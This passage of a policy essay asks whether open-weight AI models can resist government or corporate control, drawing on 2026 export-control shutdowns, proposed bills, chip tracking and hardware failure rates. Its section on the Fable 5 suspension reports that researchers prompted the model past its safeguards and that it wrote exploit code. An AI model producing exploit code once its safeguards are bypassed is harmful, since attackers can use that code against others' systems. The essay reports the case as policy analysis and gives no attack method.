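Controls on American models may also speed up diffusion. The senators warned that customers who fear sudden restrictions will move to Chinese models. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET told Gioino that price and the ability to fine-tune mattered more than fear of restrictions, though he agreed that unpredictable rules made the problem worse. A government that restricts closed models could therefore increase the use of open ones, and then feel pressure to restrict those too.

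### The three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which has become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in other ways:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
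- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

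The proposals are about the most capable systems, so they respond mainly to what leading developers can build, though the autumn attacks may have helped their sponsors win support. All three bills would centralize control by giving one department the power to block a model. But they would also add some checks, since a public law is easier to challenge in court than an unpublished agreement, and none of the bills would override stronger state laws.

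A law can slow diffusion even if diffusion didn't prompt it. Nobody can recall downloaded copies of a model, so a regulator who must approve releases would have good reason to be stricter with open weights than with hosted access. If the MONITOR Act applied to both, it could be a much greater obstacle to open developers than to companies that sell hosted access.

### The request to pause cryptography research

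In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), dated 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

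The weaknesses came to light inside two companies that keep their best models closed, so open weights didn't trigger the request. The request is also the clearest example from 2026 of a government seeking exclusive access to a capability. If the companies had agreed, an intelligence agency would have had a say in who could study how to break the encryption that protects everyone's messages. An agency that learned of a weakness first could use it to read the messages of rival states or domestic opponents. The agency might also have wanted secrecy for the more ordinary purpose of giving organisations time to replace weak encryption.

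The companies checked the NSA by not announcing the pause it wanted, but they also kept the findings to a small group. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Skinner reports that large technology companies urged organisations to adopt stronger protections sooner, after a warning from the chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare. Wide use of better encryption would make the secret less valuable to anyone who held it.

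### The British call for international rules

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from his office, he warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. He wants countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, independent checks, disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI.

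Burnham spoke six days after the NCSC reported the rise in attacks, but he stressed the danger of self-improving AI. The laboratories with the most chips and the best unreleased models are the most likely to build it, so his proposal was again mainly a response to frontier AI. An agreement among many countries would add checks if it let outsiders inspect those laboratories, but would do less if it remained a list of principles. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law, so for now his proposal gives no agency new powers over developers.

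### Public demand and the limits of the evidence

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly. That gives politicians a reason to act. But people who want slower development don't necessarily want a ban on open models or surveillance of those who run them. They might instead want stricter rules for the largest companies, which could make power less concentrated. The poll was published before the FBI's warnings and the PHP leak, so it doesn't measure how the public reacted to the worst weeks of the autumn.

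The record so far suggests that keeping models closed would not remove the pressure for central control. Closed models seem to have prompted the June order and the NSA's request about cryptography, and a government would have had reasons for both even if nobody had published a model's weights. The record is much weaker evidence that diffusion is harmless, because governments had only a few months to respond to the attacks. Frightened governments can act faster than that, as the United States did when it passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. But the AI-assisted attacks of 2026 mostly stole data or disrupted services, and were far less severe than the catastrophes that Bostrom or Drago and Laine expect to lead to central control.

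Most of the evidence comes from one year and three countries, all democracies with working courts. No comparable country lacked open models that year, so nobody can say how many of the attacks, or how much of the regulation, would have happened without them.

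## Whether hosted access and new releases can be cut off

In June 2026, the American government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with a single letter, cutting users off from a widely used AI model. This is the clearest case so far of a government reversing broad access to AI. It matters to the claim that wide diffusion is a counterweight to lock-in, because people who can use AI only while a government allows it are not independent of that government.

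### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

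On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available, as did other companies' models.

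*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow, and later reported that every other model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order removed one product, but the same capability was still available in other models.

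Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The public evidence isn't enough to establish the government's motive, but an official who wanted to punish a company could have sent the same letter.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter complained that the order "has taken the best models away from defenders". Researchers also feared that American companies would now remove abilities that defenders rely on, while Chinese developers and state-backed hackers kept theirs.

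### An uncertain legal basis

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that officials often send such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but had never sent one this broad.

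Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that the letter cited. One covers military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet the order applied to foreigners from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology. The essay gives reasons to doubt that either covers hosted access. Giving a foreigner a model's weights would probably count as an export, but a person who prompts a hosted model never receives them. The department had also previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government might reply that foreigners can distil a model from its answers. But under its rules, giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though an engineer can, with a lot of work, recover the source code from it.

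Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible, at least on its face. But he notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law fell short. By the time a legal technology company sued on 23 June, the models had been offline for 11 days, so even a government with a weak legal case could have kept people from using them for some time.

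### What restored access

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that he cited "significant progress" in daily talks with Anthropic. The government had approved each institution by name, and it kept the controls in place for everyone else until 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

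Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three conditions for lifting the restrictions: Anthropic had to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The company had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and a significant amount of compute for testing and research.

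So access returned through a bargain between one company and one department. The protest may have helped, and so may *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter in which four House members from both parties asked for the evidence and the criteria for restoring access. But neither forced the government to act, and the government had its own reason to settle, since a long ban could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry.

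The shutdown had required very few decisions. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the order or needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. After Lutnick sent the letter, the only other decision was Anthropic's, to comply.

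Withdrawing every leading American model would take only a few more letters. It would hurt the government far more than suspending two models that had been out for three days, because businesses and federal agencies would lose tools they depended on. But as the list of 26 June shows, a government could limit the damage by exempting the users it chose. A ruler could exempt the army and friendly companies but not newspapers or the opposition.

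### Interest in open models abroad

The order applied to allies as well as rivals. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that if others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects similar reactions from Britain, Germany and Finland.

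Developers of open models benefited immediately. Z.AI launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June and cited the shutdown as proof that customers couldn't rely on American models. Its shares rose 33 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. Tom's Hardware reported that Stamos said companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open models to American frontier ones "at least on the margin".

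It is less clear how much behaviour changed. Khan's remark appears in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, which also reports that 35 countries had just signed a declaration supporting an American-led AI alliance. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that companies were still making deals with American cloud providers. But the worry lasted into October, when the head of Britain's Alan Turing Institute said the country needed AI that nobody abroad could cut off, according to Stan's *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (2026).

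Local data centres alone wouldn't guarantee continued access. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warns that an American service can be cut off even when it runs on French soil. An open model on the same machines would keep working. Open weights can therefore give a country that already has chips a real measure of independence.

### Cut-offs by providers

Companies also cut off customers without being ordered to. In June 2025, Anthropic gave the coding start-up Windsurf less than a week's notice before withdrawing most of its direct access to Claude. There were reports at the time that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. That September, Anthropic barred any company more than half owned by businesses from countries where it does not offer Claude, such as China, wherever the company operated. A subsidiary in Singapore could therefore lose access because of who owned its parent.

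Users can lose access to older kinds of software too. The French council notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and that a French judge at the International Criminal Court has lost access to American digital services because of sanctions.

A provider's power to cut off access can also restrain a government. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit had used its cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft could not have done this if the unit had been running downloaded weights on its own servers. Open weights therefore protect a state that wants to monitor its subjects as well as the people who resist it.

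### If new releases stop

Nobody has to switch anything off to weaken users of open models. Their models will fall behind if developers simply stop publishing better ones.

Some developers have already become less open with their models. In June 2026, Alderson noted in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that Meta, once the best-known publisher of open models, had not released the weights of its new Muse Spark models. Alibaba was offering more of its models first through its own paid service, and some only there. Moonshot required large companies using Kimi K2.6 to display the model's name, though DeepSeek had loosened its terms. Alderson thought that within a year most of the best developers of open models might no longer publish their best work. Training is expensive, and a company that gives its model away has to earn the money back another way.

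Closed laboratories may also hold back new models. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. A few days earlier, Mills had reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, while Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If the companies kept their best models to themselves, even paying customers would have to rely on older ones.

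Governments can hold back releases as well. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but leaves out access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The June order did almost the opposite, stopping foreigners from using a model whose weights never left Anthropic's servers.

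The draft rules exempt technology that developers have already made public, which would include existing open models. The publisher of a new model covered by the list would apparently need permission, though licensing would be simpler for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A lenient licensing system would change little at first, but it would give the ministry a simple way to stop releases later.

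The strongest open models come from a few companies in China. Suppose Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI each had a 50 per cent chance of ceasing to publish within two years. If they decided independently, the chance that all four would stop would be about 6 per cent (0.5⁴). But a single decision by the Chinese government could stop all four at once. Google and OpenAI have also published open models, but Alderson ranks them somewhat behind the Chinese ones.

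So far, the strong models released in 2026 count against the gloomier forecasts. Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 in the spring and then the much larger K3, and Z.AI followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3. Alibaba hasn't stopped altogether, since Willison (2026) was running its Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop in November. However, some developers have become more selective about what they publish, and most of these releases came before China issued its draft.

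### How quickly a frozen model falls behind

A model that nobody updates can still do everything it could on the day of its release. But the lag behind the frontier grows by one month every month. If open models start *L* months behind, no new ones appear for *t* months, and capability doubles every *d* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^((*L* + *t*)/*d*)

With Mozilla's estimated lag of 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete, the results are:

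| Time without a new open model | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 7.9 | 44 |
| 2 years | 36 | 710 |

At the slower pace, when an open model can do a 7-hour task, a closed model could do a 12-hour one. A year later, the closed model could do a task of about 55 hours, while the same open model would still be limited to 7.

Being cut off from hosted access and new releases matters little for work of a fixed size, such as searching leaked files. It matters a good deal for a company defending its network against newer models, or a country whose rival keeps adding AI workers.

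Users can improve a frozen model without retraining it. *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier, 2026) describes the "harness", the software that gives a model tools and controls their use. After Mythos appeared, a Prague company used a much smaller model and a more sophisticated harness to reproduce the few Mythos hacking abilities that outsiders could verify. Another group matched Fable 5 by combining several cheaper models. Such improvements need neither huge datasets nor data centres. More computing per task also helps. In Lyptus's tests, using five times as many tokens improved results by about as much as ten months of progress. Both methods could make up for perhaps a year without new models, but the leader can also use them, with a better model and more chips.

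### Distillation and independent training

Distillation offers a longer-lasting remedy, because a developer who trains a model on a hosted model's answers keeps the new model even if the host later closes the developer's account. The French council thinks Chinese laboratories almost certainly did much of their catching up this way, whereas Lambert thinks distillation played a fairly small part in K3.

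Hosts find distillation hard to stop. Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom* describes campaigns against Claude that used 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach. *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026) reports that Anthropic built filters into Fable 5 to detect distillation, and that experts expected them to create new hurdles for Chinese laboratories.

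The White House has nevertheless accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build K3. Because of the shutdown, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than three weeks in all by the time Moonshot unveiled K3 in July. Even if the accusation is true, Moonshot probably developed much of K3 by other means, which might include distilling older models.

Distillation can replace missing open releases only if the developer has a strong base model to train, as Alderson points out, and if somebody still sells access to a better model. The open models already published could serve as that base for a while, though retraining one as large as K3 takes far more chips than running it. If companies kept their better models for internal use only, this would hold back open developers as well as ordinary customers, and the developers who rely most on distillation would suffer most.

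Training models independently requires nobody else's permission, but it is slow to start. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity over five to seven years, and in June it hadn't confirmed how it would finance its wider technology plans. By the calculation above, just two years without new open models would leave their users far behind. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggests pooling compute with countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore, which could shorten the wait. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, would rather build small, efficient models, and doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points justifies a race. Small models might be enough to keep hospitals and ministries running through another shutdown, but they would do less to restrain a country whose own models kept improving.

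## Whether downloaded models can be taken out of use

The American government shut down Fable 5 with one letter, but it cannot do the same to copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the release of weights irreversible because nobody can roll back every existing copy, and Tse and colleagues describe a downloaded model as "impossible to retract". If that settled the matter, open weights would guarantee access that nobody can withdraw, which is one of the things a counterweight needs.

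A government that wanted to erase a popular model would have to find every copy, because people could make new ones from any it missed. Kimi K3, for example, takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 31 hours to download over a 100-megabit connection. Anyone who has downloaded it can then pass it on by hand. Cubans have shared films and software this way for years through the *paquete semanal*, a weekly collection of roughly a terabyte that couriers carry from house to house.

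Running the model is harder than keeping a copy. K3 needs at least 18 H100 chips, plus electricity, cooling and staff. A consolidator could ignore the files and target the chips, the companies that rent them out and the people who use them. Partial success could be enough, because if a million people kept a copy but only a few hundred could run it at scale, the model wouldn't be much of a counterweight. Smaller models are much harder to suppress because they run on ordinary laptops and gaming cards, but they are further behind the frontier.

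### How a consolidator could stop people from running a model

| Lever | What it requires | Who could apply it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and liability | A legal definition of the banned model, and courts willing to enforce it | Any state, on its own territory | Private use, disguised models, users abroad |
| Pressure on cloud firms and download sites | A few large companies that comply | Mainly the United States, where the largest ones are based | File-sharing networks, foreign hosts, copies on private machines |
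| Control of new chips | Control of the factories or their suppliers | The chip-producing states together | Chips already sold, and production outside the group |
| Location checks and licences in chips | Features that the designer builds in | Chip designers and the governments they answer to | Older chips, and gaming cards unless the rules cover them |
| Network shutdown | Control of a country's internet connections | Most governments, at home | Models on local machines, some satellite links |
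| Seizure | Knowledge of where the machines are, and police or soldiers | Any state at home, but only by force abroad | Small or hidden sites |

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a ban on open models can be enforced, though many people think it can't. Users get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers that belong to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban could reach all of these companies. He points out that governments enforce laws on guns and copyright even though some people break them. A ban would push a model onto criminal parts of the internet, where ordinary companies wouldn't want to look for it. He thinks the real gap is hosts and users outside American jurisdiction, which he would close through cooperation with China. He wants to ban only models that fail safety tests, but the same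 method would work against any model a ruler disliked.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* says such a ban would miss copies that circulate on file-sharing networks and copies that companies can run in data centres with no outside connection, where regulators can't see them. Companies also retrain, compress and distil models until it is hard to say where the foreign model ends and a new one begins. Developers can embed a fingerprint in a model so that investigators can recognise models derived from it, but Tse and colleagues say such signals are harder to preserve when users can change the weights.

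A regulator could avoid much of this investigation by making hosts liable for what they run. A large cloud company has a lot to lose and would probably refuse suspect models without waiting for proof. Hospitals, newspapers and opposition parties that rent their machines would then lose the model, while people who could hide their own machines would keep it.

Chips are easier to control than files. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 factories needed to make AI chips. Three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that states acting together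 could track every new AI chip, or halt production if tracking failed. A factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build secretly today.

Finding chips that are already in use is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's counts, which cover 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them, but its catalogue of large data centres accounted for only 15 per cent of the total. China had about 1.1 million of the untraced chips, and the other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. An agency with search warrants could do better than researchers using public records, but would still struggle to find small sites. Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site half that size could load more than 250 copies of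 K3.

If a tenth of the 3.4 million chips stayed hidden, and each had as much memory as an H100, they could together load almost 19,000 copies of K3. That is plenty for searching documents, defending networks or planning a campaign. But the hidden chips would be less than 2 per cent of the world's AI chips, so their owners would do badly in any contest where the side with more AI labour wins.

A location check would help the searchers. A server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The check shows roughly which country the chip is in, but not which building it is in or which model it is running. A licence that needs regular renewal, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, is more powerful, because the owner can't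 avoid it by disconnecting the chip from the internet. But the designer has to build the licence in. A firmware update might add one to some older chips, though their owners could refuse to install it.

### The American debate over Chinese models

American officials considered several of these measures in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an official warning about the laboratories. A proposed executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, and Commerce circulated draft rules based on its powers over supply chains. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation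 blocked all four. The Biden administration's 2025 rule on exporting advanced weights had also exempted any that were publicly available, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains.

US pressure over the copying of American models grew in 2026. In April, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a bill that would have the government consider blacklisting or sanctioning Chinese and Russian entities that copied American models (Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026)). Moonshot, which denied the White House's accusation of distillation, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July, while officials were still discussing what to do.

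The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting on the White House's options, which included sanctions, a blacklist of Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* adds a national emergency declaration, a ban on using the models in government systems, and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. The US government couldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, so most of these measures would have worked by restricting what American companies could buy, host or use.

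The legal basis for such measures was uncertain. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Open Source For You that a ban was ultimately impossible because the weights were freely available, and that it could raise free-speech issues. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech. The emergency powers law exempts "informational materials", which was one reason judges blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. An article in Just Security recommends that a company alleging theft instead go to the International Trade Commission, which can bar infringing imports. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the commission's power covers physical goods, not files sent over the internet.

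The industry's opposition seems to have mattered more than the legal doubts. According to the Times, OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would use a ban to lock in their market position, so they lobbied against it privately and through the July open letter. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power. The administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive.

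This retreat is evidence that diffusion can create powerful defenders, since companies that profit from open models had good reason to protect them. Nobody tried to enforce a ban, so the retreat is not evidence that one would have failed. The defenders were also among the largest companies in the country, and a ruler who already controlled those companies would have faced much less resistance.

Governments can also restrict models without banning them. One of Axios' sources described a "slower and more durable" approach that relies on procurement rules, the threat of blacklisting and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models. Smalley reports that in November the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A company that works for the government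 might drop the models everywhere rather than keep two separate systems.

That month, *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asked what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own technology. The summer's debate had left these questions open. In July, the Atlantic Council had asked how a ban would treat models on local servers, improved versions and derivatives hosted abroad. A strict ban would require inspectors inside private data centres and might cover products whose makers didn't know they contained a banned model, while a lenient one would let companies keep a banned model by modifying it. A ban that reached American cloud companies could also remove a model from rented servers in Paris or São Paulo, whatever the local government wanted, and only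 countries with their own machines could ignore it.

### How long existing chips would last

Cutting off the supply of new chips wouldn't affect a downloaded model on the first day, but the machines that run it would gradually fail. If a fraction *f* of the chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share left after *t* years is

(1 − *f*)^*t*

The most widely quoted failure rate comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 405B model. TrendForce reports that the 16,384 H100s had 148 chip failures and 72 memory failures in 54 days. That is 1.3 per cent of the chips, or about 9 per cent a year, which would leave 39 per cent of them working after ten years. But Meta was counting interruptions to a training run, and a chip that interrupts a run may work again after a repair or a restart.

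The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory has a longer record, from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) uses data in which 4,220 of Titan's 19,319 graphics chips, about 22 per cent, failed at least once in almost seven years. That is roughly 3.5 per cent a year, or somewhat more, since the operators didn't observe every chip for the whole period. Chips near the cold-air supply lasted longer. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, notes that more than 95 per cent of the chips in the best-cooled part of each cabinet survived for three years.

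*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, estimates a much higher rate of loss from the same machine: 30 per cent a year, based on an average chip life of 2.8 years. That is hard to reconcile with a record in which more than three quarters of the chips had no failure. The average probably covers only the chips that failed.

The table applies each rate to a university that starts with 180 H100s, enough to load ten copies of K3.

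| Annual loss | Basis | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Copies of K3 after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | Titan, best-cooled chips | 92% | 84% | 8 |
| 3.5% | Titan, all chips | 84% | 70% | 7 |
| 9% | Meta's H100s | 62% | 39% | 3 |
| 30% | GATE | 17% | 3% | 0 |

The true failure rate of today's chips is unknown because few of them are old enough. An analyst quoted by SpaceDaily thinks AI processors fail more often than older ones because they run so hot. But Goedecke cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. The rate would also change over time. Chips wear out faster as they age, but owners who knew they couldn't buy more would run them gently and salvage parts.

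A consolidator could speed up the losses by controlling repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that hardware fails in 2 to 5 per cent of its AI systems each month, and that the supplier had to fix many of these failures. If the supplier refused and 2 per cent of systems were lost each month, 78 per cent would remain after one year and 9 per cent after ten. *ReviveMoE* also describes a way for a large model to recover quickly without waiting for the broken hardware to return. Such methods would help holdouts keep running models on their remaining hardware.

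A holdout cut off from new chips falls behind more because the consolidator's stock keeps growing than because its own chips wear out. Suppose the holdout loses 9 per cent of its chips a year while the consolidator's stock doubles annually. The consolidator's advantage would grow almost elevenfold in three years, and it would grow eightfold even if the holdout's chips never failed. Cutting off new chips would therefore weaken a holdout long before its old ones failed, but would take many years to stop people from using a downloaded model for modest tasks.

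### Encryption, muskets and internet shutdowns

The American export controls on encryption that Kapoor and Narayanan recall did not keep the software in the United States. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread abroad soon after he released it in 1991. Supporters later printed its source code in books, which the rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the software. The government lifted most of the controls in 2000. *The crypto wars are back*, a blog post by the security company Corgea, presents this as a complete victory for openness and predicts the same for AI.

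American export controls on encryption affected ordinary users while they lasted. American companies sold foreigners browsers with 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one of these keys in eight days. Determined people could get strong encryption, but most people used whatever came with their software. A ban on open models would probably divide users in a similar way. Large models would also be harder to keep using than the encryption program PGP, which ran on any home computer, because they need much more powerful hardware.

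Tokugawa Japan (1603–1868) is the best-known case of a state that seemed to give up a weapon it already had. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin described how the shoguns brought gunsmiths under central control, required official permission for gun orders and then approved fewer of them. In Perrin's telling, Japan had been among the world's leading users of firearms but largely returned to the sword.

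Other historians doubt that the guns went away. David Howell argued in 2009 that farmers kept large numbers of them throughout the period, mainly to drive off wild animals. He argued that the authorities registered and licensed these guns more than they removed them. Yet villagers seldom fired them at officials, even during protests. If Howell is right, the shoguns' rule survived wide ownership of a weapon because the owners didn't organise to use it in war. Control of production also worked only while Tokugawa Japan was isolated, with few foreign contacts and no serious foreign threat for two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate and its opponents both hurried to buy modern guns.

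Internet shutdowns show how quickly a state can act at home. Egypt cut off almost all access for about five days in 2011, and India kept Kashmir offline for months from August 2019. In January 2026, during nationwide protests, Iran's government blocked nearly all internet traffic for more than two weeks. Some Iranians still got online through smuggled Starlink satellite terminals, which the authorities tried to jam.

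An internet shutdown immediately cuts off access to models hosted abroad, but a model on a local machine keeps working. An Iranian journalist with an open model on a laptop could have continued to search documents or translate testimony, but would have had trouble publishing the results. Shutdowns are expensive because businesses need the internet. Iran has spent years building a domestic network so that banks and state services can run without outside connections, and a consolidator could use a similar network to provide AI only to loyal organisations.

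### How the answer depends on the consolidator

A state acting alone can remove a model from most large organisations on its territory. The United States could do far more, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute and Washington can give orders about their data centres abroad. But people elsewhere could continue to use the model on their own machines, and foreign developers could publish new models. Partial removal might be enough for a ruler who only wanted to disarm opponents at home, but it would not produce global lock-in unless the ruler could also subdue other countries.

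The chip-producing states could do more if they acted together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that countries jointly monitor chip production and ban new AI chips if monitoring fails. The proposal is meant to prevent a catastrophe, but a coalition could use the same controls to supply chips to its members and deny them to everyone else. Such a coalition would need every important supplier to take part, so the Netherlands or Taiwan could block it by refusing.

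China is the largest gap in such a plan because it makes some of its own AI chips. The United States has also relaxed its controls, and Lawfare reports that a January 2026 rule could let China buy almost 900,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H200, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce that year. Even without those imports, China could replace many of its failing chips and run open models indefinitely, though it would fall further behind a coalition that kept the best factories. If China joined the coalition, no other country could soon make up for the lost chip supply, but holdouts' existing chips would still give them years to resist or bargain.

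A consolidator with far stronger AI than anyone else might break into any networked machine and damage the weights before the chips fail, or spread altered copies with hidden flaws. Users could protect themselves by keeping a copy offline and comparing its digital fingerprint with a trusted record. But the consolidator might find hidden machines through power bills, purchase records and informants, and watch anyone likely to own one. Under the kind of surveillance that Finnveden and colleagues describe, people could still have the file but not dare to run it. The estimates of hidden chips and failure rates are of little use in this case, because they are based on the assumption that a consolidator searches about as well as governments do today.
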